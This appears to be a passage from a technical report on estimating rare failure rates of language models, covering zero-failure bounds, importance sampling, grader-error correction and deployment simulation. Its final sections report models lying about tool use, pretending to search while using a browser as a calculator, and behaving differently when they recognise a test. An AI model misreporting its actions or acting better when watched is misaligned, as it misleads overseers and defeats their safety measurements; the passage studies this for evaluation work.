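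A system can also change without a deliberate repair, through retraining or new settings. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a specification from the standards body ETSI that treats such change as normal and calls for recurring measurement. Recurring measurement produces valid intervals only if developers record which version of the system each trial tested.

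Repairing and retesting a model until it passes is another form of optional stopping. Suppose a test requires 299 trials without a failure, enough for a 95% upper bound on the failure rate below 1%, and the developer repairs the model after each failed test. If the true failure rate is 1% and the repairs do nothing, each fresh test has about a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten tests passes is about 40%.

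Error spending fixes this too. The developer can allow 2.5% error for the first version, 1.25% for the second, 0.625% for the third, and so on. The first version then needs 368 clean trials, the second 437 and the third 505, all on fresh requests. Each later version needs about 69 more trials than the one before, and the chance of ever passing a version with a failure rate of 1% or more stays below 5%.

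## Estimating failures too rare to observe by ordinary testing

The zero-failure bound falls only in inverse proportion to the number of trials, so a claim about very rare failures requires a very large test. The table gives the number of independent trials a developer must run without a failure to bring the upper bound down to a given rate.

| Failure rate | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
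| One in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| One in ten million | about 30 million | about 46 million |

An expert grading one response a minute would need about 500,000 hours to grade 30 million. Yet a service with a billion requests a day would still have about 100 failures a day if one request in ten million failed.

### The same limit in software reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Aircraft designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years of running a thousand copies of the system continuously.

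Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. One proposal was to run separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 100 million. But joint failures this rare make independence hard to check, and doing so directly would take about 300 million tests. The same problem arises when a developer multiplies a model's failure rate by the failure rate of a separate safety filter.

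Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a run of trials without failure is weak evidence about a much longer future run. If every failure rate was equally plausible before testing, then after n trials without failure, the chance that the next m all pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 such trials, the chance is about even for the next 1,000 and about 0.1% for the next million.

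### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, from July 2026, Bandana Kaur calculates the strength of the evidence from a clean result, meaning a test without failures. The calculation compares a higher possible failure rate, p_high, with a lower one, p_low. A clean result has probability (1 − p_high)^n under the higher rate and (1 − p_low)^n under the lower one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

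[(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds on the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio near zero makes the higher rate very unlikely.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, and compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A test with no failures is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before such a test should still give the higher one a 44% chance afterwards.

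To bring the ratio down to a target T, the developer needs about

n = −ln(T) / (p_high − p_low)

clean trials. If p_low is half of p_high, halving the odds takes 138 trials when p_high is 1%, 1,386 when it is 0.1% and 13,862 when it is 0.01%. The formula also gives a threshold for any fixed number of trials. With 520 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if p_high is below about 0.27%. With 100,000, which Kaur treats as the most a developer could afford, the threshold is about one in 72,000. For failures rarer than that, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

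The target can be based on how harmful each error would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the target should be 0.01. A test with no failures then needs 915 trials to reach the target when p_high is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

Above the threshold, a test with no failures is strong evidence for the lower rate. With 520 prompts, that result is 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Even exactly one failure is 7 times as likely at the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five failures on average.

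The calculation assumes independent trials and a fixed rule for what counts as a failure. Counting borderline responses as failures raises the failure rate, possibly above the threshold. The calculation also gives no information about prompts unlike those in the test, or about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

Kaur applies the same formula to a whole campaign by a skilled attacker. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. About 4,400 clean prompts would give the same ratio when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 1.5. To measure the 90%, a developer has to run the campaign against models known to be unsafe. Each campaign counts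 as one trial, however many prompts the attacker tries, because each prompt depends on the results of earlier ones.

### Does the argument depend on the two rates?

Kaur sets the lower rate at half the higher one because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. Other choices give very different ratios. The same 520 clean prompts are 143 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 1%, but only 1.7 times as likely with even a perfectly safe model as with one that has a rate of 0.1%.

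This follows from the formula for n, which depends on the difference between the two rates. Compared with setting p_low to half of p_high, setting it to zero halves the number of trials needed, and setting it to 90% of p_high multiplies the number by five. The exact threshold is therefore partly a convention. But for any fixed ratio between the two rates, failures that are ten times rarer require ten times as many trials.

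Comparing only two rates also leaves out much of what a clean result shows. Suppose a developer initially considers rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely. A run of 520 clean prompts nearly rules out the two highest rates, reducing their combined probability from 50% to 0.3%, and lowers the expected rate from 2.8% to 0.05%. It does little to distinguish the two lowest rates, leaving a 38% probability for 0.1% and 61% for 0.01%.

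### The conservative Bayesian reply

Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines testing with other evidence. Few people could defend a full prior for failure rates as low as one in ten million, so the developer states only one belief about the rate. For example, the developer might be 90% sure, from the system's design and history, that the rate is at most one in ten million. The analysis then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with this belief.

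If the developer wants to claim a rate below one in 100,000, that prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in ten million and 10% just above one in 100,000. The analysis again compares two rates, but the claim and the earlier evidence now determine them. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 75,500 trials without a failure, a quarter of the usual number.

The reduction in trials comes entirely from the developer's 90% prior confidence. If the developer is only 50% sure beforehand, the test needs about 297,000 trials, almost as many as without a prior. If the developer is 90% sure only that the rate is at most one in 100,000, no number of failure-free trials will raise the confidence. This is because the least favourable prior then puts all the probability at or just above the limit, where failure-free trials can't distinguish acceptable rates from unacceptable ones.

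For a simple control program, a mathematical proof or a long record of similar systems might justify such a belief. It's hard to see what would justify it for a language model, whose developers did not program its behaviour line by line.

### Importance sampling

Another approach is to make failures more common in the test. In importance sampling, the developer draws failure-prone inputs more often than users send them and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. The weighted estimate for the invented assistant is a simple example, where the failure-prone inputs are adversarial requests.

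Let P(z) be the probability of input z in real use and Q(z) its probability in the test. After N trials, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × Σ f(z_i) × P(z_i) / Q(z_i)

where f(z_i) is 1 if trial i fails and 0 otherwise. If p(z) is the chance of failure on input z and μ is the overall failure rate, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × [Σ p(z) × P(z)² / Q(z) − μ²]

The variance is small if the test draws heavily on the inputs that cause most failures, but very large if failures occur on inputs that are much rarer in the test than in use.

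For example, suppose 0.1% of requests to a model involve old units of measurement. The model fails on 1% of these and on nothing else, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, or 0.001%. In 10,000 ordinary trials, the developer would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If half the trials involved old units instead, about 50 would fail. Each failure would have a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate would be

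50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.001%

with a standard error of 0.00014 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million trials for the same precision.

The estimate will be too low if the sampling scheme misses a group of requests on which the model fails. Suppose 1% of requests concern an obscure programming language, and the model fails on 0.5% of those. The true overall rate is then 0.006%. If the test includes no such requests, the estimate will still be about 0.001%, with a 95% interval from 0.0007% to 0.0013%.

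The usual precaution is to give every input some chance of selection. If the other 5,000 trials are random draws from all remaining requests, about 50 will concern the programming language, but there is a 78% chance that none of them fails. If one does, its weight is about 2, and the estimate rises to 0.021%. The estimate is now correct on average, but it is usually six times too low and sometimes more than three times too high.

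Even if none of the 5,000 other trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate among those requests is 0.06%, or 60 times the estimate. Ten thousand ordinary trials without a failure would have given an upper bound of 0.03%. Importance sampling measures known weaknesses efficiently, but it lowers the bound on the overall rate only if the developer has good reason to believe the other inputs are safe.

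### Measuring Five-Nines Reliability

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to find failure-prone inputs. The researchers took nine school maths problems and replaced the names and numbers with blanks, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. Three fairly small models answered each version 16 to 40 times. A trial failed if a majority vote over several of these answers was wrong or tied.

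Their sampling scheme, the cross-entropy method, works as follows:

1. Draw versions of the problem at random and record which ones fail.
2. For each blank, raise the probability of values that appeared in failures, with weights that correct for how often the program drew them.
3. Repeat with the new probabilities, for ten rounds in all.
4. Mix the final scheme with 10%, 30% or 50% of uniformly random draws, so that no version has a negligible chance of selection.

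Importance sampling works best when a few values cause most failures. On one problem, with 16 answers per vote, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from versions containing the number 35, apparently because the model often multiplied 35 by 43 incorrectly. Importance sampling needed 156 times fewer trials there than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. With four answers per vote, random errors spread the failures over many versions, and the method saved almost no trials. In all other cases, the reduction in trials ranged from none to a factor of 17.

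These figures are best cases because Kim and colleagues tried many combinations of settings, kept those whose 99% intervals had roughly the right coverage, and reported the most efficient. They could check coverage because they had already calculated the true rates from their stored answers, which a developer facing an unknown rate couldn't do.

The estimates differ between models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time. Both rates are far above 0.001%, the failure rate meant by "five nines" in the title.

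In the study, one model gave about 1.6 million answers to each problem, far more than Kaur's limit of 100,000 trials. A program could grade these answers, whereas many safety tests need slower judgement. Maths templates also have the advantage that the experimenters know P(z) exactly. With real requests, a developer would have to estimate P(z) or rely on strata with known weights.

### Rare responses to a single prompt

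Failures can also be rare among a model's responses to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response to each request, choosing the most likely word at each step, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

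To avoid generating so many responses, they sampled from an altered copy of the model that was more likely to respond harmfully. They weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but the method requires access to the model's internals.

Angell and colleagues checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per request and left out requests that produced no harmful responses in that sample. The check therefore provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000, although some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

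A precise estimate of the failure rate for one wording of a request may also be a poor guide to the rate for another. Another model wrote 25 rewordings of each request, which were not meant to trick the models under test. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

### Forecasting from the worst results of a smaller test

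If a few prompts carry most of the risk, the developer needs to know how bad the worst prompt will be among the many that users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a smaller test. For each test prompt they estimated p, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln(p))

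They then used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls almost linearly at high scores. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts.

In a simplified example with only two points, suppose the tenth-highest p in a test of 1,000 prompts is 0.1% and the highest is 1%. As prompts become ten times rarer, −ln(p) falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If this pattern continues, the highest p would be about 4.6% among 10,000 prompts, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million.

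The forecast relies on the pattern continuing beyond the data. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 belongs to a separate class that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one, so the fitted line will almost certainly miss the class. If users then send 100,000 prompts, the chance that at least one belongs to the class is 86%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller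 experiment that sampled whole responses, the method was right three-quarters of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model would violate this assumption. Jones and colleagues also leave intervals for the forecasts to later work. A low forecast can't replace an upper bound on the failure rate, though a high one is a useful warning.

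Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast, using 30% of their rewordings to predict the worst results among the other 70%. The forecast was accurate, but they divided the rewordings at random. Almost every original request therefore had rewordings in both parts, which made the test easier than predicting results on new topics would be.

### Splitting promising responses

Splitting is a way to sample rare responses from the original model without an altered copy. It breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones:

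P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level)

For example, an event with a probability of one in 100,000 might have five stages, each with a 10% chance of being reached from the one before. The sampler starts 1,000 responses, keeps the 100 or so that reach the first stage, copies them to make 1,000 again, and continues toward the next stage. In the ideal case, 5,000 partial responses would estimate the probability with a relative standard error of about 21%. Ordinary sampling of 5,000 complete responses would have a 95% chance of finding no failures.

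In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply this idea while a model is writing. They pause at intervals and group the unfinished responses by signs of how likely each is to fail. They then copy responses in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some from the others, keeping each group's total weight the same. Once the responses are finished, they add up the weights of those that failed to estimate the failure rate. They prove that this estimate is right on average however they form the groups.

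Precision still depends on the grouping. In a test with a very small story-writing model, one prompt led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best grouping was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, while grouping by a toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient. With random groups, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run was not reliable.

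Weighted ensemble sampling has a clear advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. When Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples, the method of Angell and colleagues, which had concentrated on the original kind of failure, gave an estimate 58% too low. The best versions of weighted ensemble sampling were within 2%, because they drew on the full range of the original model's responses.

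In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study even rarer events, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They report that importance sampling over input texts often finds no text that triggers the event, and so estimates the probability as zero. Their alternative applies splitting to a model's internal states instead of to texts. It avoids many of these zeros, but its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the states that real inputs produce. They also found that the best method depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so a method that tends to overestimate can be preferable when missing a catastrophic failure is much worse than a false alarm.

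### Lower bounds that are certain

A developer with access to a model's word-by-word probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any response by multiplying them. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation in searching the tree of possible responses for harmful ones. The probabilities of the harmful responses found add up to a lower bound on the total probability of harm, because any missed responses could only increase the total. This bound needs no confidence level, but it does require a correct grader and a definition of harm under which a response with a harmful opening stays harmful whatever follows.

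For one prompt to a small Llama model, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful response was about four in ten million. With the same amount of generated text, ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses and gave a 95% interval from 0% to about 5%. The lower bound proves that harmful responses are possible, which the sample could not, but the interval's upper limit is still about 100,000 times as large as that bound.

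A lower bound on the failure rate can disprove a claim that a model is safe but can't prove it. A bound of four in ten million disproves the claim that the model never responds harmfully to this prompt, but the true rate could still be one in a million or 5%. A bound close to zero may mean only that the search ended early or looked in the wrong places, so a poor search can give a dangerous model a bound as low as a safe model's.

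In principle, the developer could also use the same tree to get a guaranteed upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of harmless responses and subtracting the total from 1. But there are so many harmless responses, most of them very improbable, that any feasible search would miss most of their combined probability and leave the upper bound close to 100%.

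## Allowing for grader error and unrepresentative tests

The bounds so far assume that the grader labels every trial correctly and that the test requests resemble the ones users send. If either assumption is false, running more trials just narrows the interval around the wrong failure rate.

### How an interval narrows around the wrong number

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good responses that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the share of all responses that the grader flags is

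q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good responses. Then

q = 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.005 = 0.59%

The flagged rate is almost six times the true rate, because good responses outnumber failures by about a thousand to one, and about 85% of the flags are false alarms. The 95% interval would run from about 0.54% to 0.64% after 100,000 trials, and from about 0.57% to 0.60% after a million. The same grader barely changes the estimate when failures are common. At a true rate of 8%, it flags 7.7% of responses.

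### Rogan and Gladen's correction

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease surveys with imperfect screening tests:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.0059 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) recovers the true rate of 0.1%.

If s and f are the same in every stratum of the invented data set, the correction raises the adversarial rate from 8% to 8.4% and lowers the sensitive rate from 1% to 0.56%. The everyday rate becomes −0.56%, which is impossible. A grader with a 0.5% false-alarm rate would flag about five of 1,000 good responses, with less than a 1% chance of flagging none. The false-alarm rate on everyday requests must therefore be lower than 0.5%, so the developer has to measure s and f separately in each stratum.

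The correction is also very sensitive to errors in f when failures are rare. If the developer believes f is 0.4% when it is 0.5%, the corrected rate rises from 0.10% to 0.21%. If they believe f is 0.6%, the corrected rate is negative. A much larger error in s, such as believing it is 80% when it is 90%, raises the corrected rate only to 0.11%.

### Carrying the grader's uncertainty into the interval

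The developer learns s and f by comparing the grader's labels with those of human experts, so both are estimates with sampling errors of their own. If the developer estimates q, s and f from separate samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(q) + p² × Var(s) + (1 − p)² × Var(f)] / (s − f)²

Suppose the grader flags 590 of 100,000 responses. In a separate check, it catches 90 of 100 known failures and wrongly flags 10 of 2,000 known good responses. The corrected failure rate, p, is 0.10%, with a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. About 98% of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate, f, because p² is tiny and (1 − p)² is almost 1, so grading another million responses would barely reduce the standard error.

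An interval based on this standard error would include zero, and its one-sided upper bound would be about 0.39%. The developer would have gotten a smaller standard error, about 0.07 percentage points, by ignoring the grader and having the experts label 2,100 randomly drawn responses.

It is better to have the experts check every flagged response. They would look at 590 responses and confirm about 90 failures, which removes the false alarms. Dividing the confirmed rate of 0.09% by the sensitivity of 90% gives 0.10% again, but the standard error falls to 0.011 percentage points. This takes 690 expert judgements, including the 100 known failures.

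However, the 100 known failures must resemble the failures in the test. Developers often collect such examples from red-team exercises, which may produce unusually obvious failures. If the grader catches 90% of those but only 45% of subtle everyday failures, the true rate is twice the estimate, and the standard error does not reflect this bias.

### When the grader flags nothing

A grader that misses failures also weakens a clean result. If the grader flags no responses in n trials, the zero-failure bound applies to the flagged rate, which is at least p × s. The bound on the true rate is therefore

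3 / (n × s)

If the grader catches half of the failures, the bound doubles, from 0.30% to 0.60% for the everyday stratum. False alarms don't affect this argument, because they could only have added flags.

Uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity, s, raises the bound further. Suppose the developer knows only that the grader caught 10 of 20 known failures. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the developer gets an upper bound of 0.37% on the flagged rate and a lower bound of 27% on the sensitivity. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the true failure rate. If the grader had caught 100 of 200 known failures, the lower bound on its sensitivity would be 43%, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.86%.

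### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap labels from a grader with a few human ones, without estimating s and f separately. In its basic form, the estimate is

grader's rate on the large sample + (human rate − grader's rate on the small sample)

The bracketed term estimates the grader's average error, so adding it removes that error on average, whatever its cause. This requires that the two samples come from the same population and that the human labels are correct.

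For example, suppose the developer draws 10,500 new adversarial requests. The grader flags 9.0% of 10,000 responses. In the other 500, people find 40 failures (8.0%) and the grader flags 47 (9.4%), including 36 of the real failures. The estimate is

9.0% + (8.0% − 9.4%) = 7.6%

The standard error depends mainly on how often the grader and the humans disagree. Here they disagree on 15 of the 500 responses, and the standard error is 0.82 points, compared with 1.21 points using the human labels alone.

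A later version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's labels by a weight λ chosen to minimise the variance. A weight of zero removes the grader's labels from the estimate, so a bad grader does little harm in large samples. In this example, the best weight is about 0.72, and the standard error falls to 0.73 points. Without the grader, it would take about 1,360 human labels, rather than 500, to get the same standard error.

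*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies PPI++ separately in each stratum, with its own λ, and adds up the results using the stratum weights. This helps if the grader is too harsh on one kind of response and too lenient on another, or less reliable on one kind. In simulations with such differences, ordinary PPI++ was barely better than using human labels alone, while the stratified version was much better. When the strata were alike, stratifying did not help.

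They also tested the method on real data, using the grader's own predictions to define ten strata. On Seahorse, a collection of machine-written summaries in several languages, 300 human ratings combined with the grader's predictions gave about the same precision as 600 human ratings would have given alone. Compared with using only human labels, PPI++ narrowed the interval by about 10%, and the stratified method narrowed it by about 20%.

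Most safety tests involve rarer failures, so the grader's labels can reduce the variance less. With the grader from the first example and a true failure rate of 0.1%, no weighting of the labels can reduce the variance by more than about 14%, because most of the flags are false alarms. If the grader's false-alarm rate were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the maximum reduction would be about 58%.

The intervals also rely on a normal approximation, and Fisch and colleagues warn that the coverage guarantee holds only as samples grow. If people find no failures in the small sample, the estimated λ is zero and PPI++ returns an interval from 0% to 0%, as the Wald interval does. The developer should then use the zero-failure bound for the human-labelled trials.

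### Constrained maximum likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) returns to modelling s and f directly. The method uses a small sample with both human and grader labels and a large one with only grader labels. It estimates p, s and f by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make all the observed labels most probable while keeping s and f within ranges calculated from the small sample. These ranges are 75% credible intervals with uniform priors.

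The method assumes that human labels are correct, that trials are independent, and that the grader has the same s and f in both samples. A stratified version divides responses into strata by the grader's confidence and allows s and f to differ between strata.

The constraint reduces variance but can introduce bias. Shen and colleagues studied this trade-off in a simpler case, where the developer fixes s and f at single values. If those values are slightly wrong, the bias remains however large the samples grow, so the constraint helps most when human labels are scarce. An error in s has p / (1 − p) times the effect of an equal error in f, where p is the failure rate. When p is 0.1%, an error in f therefore matters about a thousand times as much. Shen and colleagues did not prove results for the ranges used in practice, which they calculate from the same labels they use for the estimate.

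In one experiment, a small language model classified online comments as toxic or not, and a larger one graded its answers. The constrained method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, and the stratified version reduced it by up to about 23%. Another experiment estimated the share of unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. There, the constrained method reduced the error by about 9%, and the stratified version reduced it by more than 30% when there were few human labels. A 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels.

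The results for rare failures are much less encouraging. In a simulation with a true rate of 1%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, the grader caught 99% of failures and had a 1% false-alarm rate. The constrained estimates averaged 1.8%, with a root-mean-square error of 7.7 percentage points. Averaging the 100 human labels would have given an error of 1.0 point. A few very high estimates probably account for the difference. At a true rate of 2%, the method's error was 1.2 points, slightly lower than the 1.4 points from human labels alone.

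The constraint can also hide real failures. Suppose people find no failures in 100 responses and the grader flags none of them. The permitted range for f then starts at 0.13%. If the grader flags 0.1% of the large sample, false alarms alone can explain every flag, so the best-fitting failure rate is zero even if all the flags are correct. The experiments measured the error of the estimates, not the coverage of intervals, so they don't support using this method to set an upper bound on the rate of a rare failure.

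### Simulating a deployment

Even a perfect grader can't correct for test requests that differ from real ones. One remedy is the simulation mentioned earlier, in which a new model replies in real conversations that users had with a previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
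2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind, and use the share of flagged responses as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. The sample included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

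For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about tool use. They registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but the researchers did not look at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, they also corrected two errors in the baseline figures.

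OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across releases. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Rate for previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
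| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### How the forecasts compare with simpler ones

The researchers compared the simulation with "challenging prompts", a standard OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The success rates of 92% and 54% quoted earlier come from 13 cases in three releases. In each case, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

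There are only 13 cases, and the 95% intervals for the two success rates overlap (64% to 99.8% for the simulation, 25% to 81% for the challenging prompts). Three of the five cases in which only the simulation was right concern extremist content. The challenging prompts had produced no failures of this kind in any model, so they predicted no change, which counted as a mistake. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

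Predicting that each rate would stay the same (the previous-rate baseline) was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this baseline on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that the simulation is better overall. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful for large changes, which a developer most wants to know about, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much.

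The simulation also estimated the rates better than the challenging prompts did on 6 of 9 kinds (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this result as confirmation, because they made corrections after seeing the outcomes. The baseline was also weak, since it predicted each rate from a line fitted to only three earlier models.

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, produced the largest error. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the forecast came from about 200,000 responses, it was based on about three cases, and a 95% interval for sampling error alone would have run from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, with the real rate eight times its upper limit.

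### Simulated environment or changed prompts

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own real conversations. The model and the prompts are the same, so any difference between the simulated and real rates must come from the simulated environment. The researchers also compared simulations of GPT-5.4 on prompts from the old and new releases to isolate the effect of the change in prompts.

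The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software used in ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this difference. Tools are harder to simulate realistically because search results and files change over time. In a separate experiment with coding agents, a second language model imitated the tools' responses. When that model had enough information about the original session, a third model could no longer distinguish real sessions from simulated ones.

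The developer can check the environment before a release by running the current model on its own past conversations, but using the result to correct the next model's forecast may not make it more accurate. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment at a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in real use. Scaling up the forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to 54, closer to the real rate of 63.4. For sexual content, the same correction would have made the forecast less accurate. Across the nine kinds of content with published figures, it would have made forecasts worse about as often as it improved them.

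The changes in prompts mattered less in this study, but Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from successive versions of similar models. A new product feature could change people's requests much more. The rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of the weekly variation.

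An evaluator without access to private conversations can use public ones. Estimates based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a data set collected in 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent OpenAI data.

None of these comparisons tests the grader, a version of GPT-5, because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would add 10 cases per 100,000 to both figures. The two could then match closely even if most of the flagged responses were harmless.

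The automatic search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar weakness. It found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and the researchers concluded that none occurs in more than about 0.003% of responses. This assumes that the search would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses. The main evidence for that is one success on past data, when the search found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1. OpenAI also does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

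### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Let a be the share of trials in which the model recognises a test. The measured failure rate is then

a × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model fails 0.2% of the time when it recognises a test and 2% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of test trials, its measured failure rate is 0.38%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in real use is 1.9%, five times as high. Tests can also overstate the failure rate. OpenAI, for example, found that models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

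Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 recognises different tests. They had a separate copy of the model classify conversations as tests or real use, and used monitors to search the original model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test.

| Share of conversations | Real use | Simulated deployment | Six kinds of ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
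| Reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The first row shows only that the model could recognise the tests when asked, often from their format, such as exam-style questions. The model may not have considered whether it was being tested while it worked. The other rows are closer to the behaviour that matters, but they leave out any suspicions the model didn't write down. Some of the contrast may come from the tasks, since the ordinary tests included difficult coding and mathematics problems that few ChatGPT users submit.

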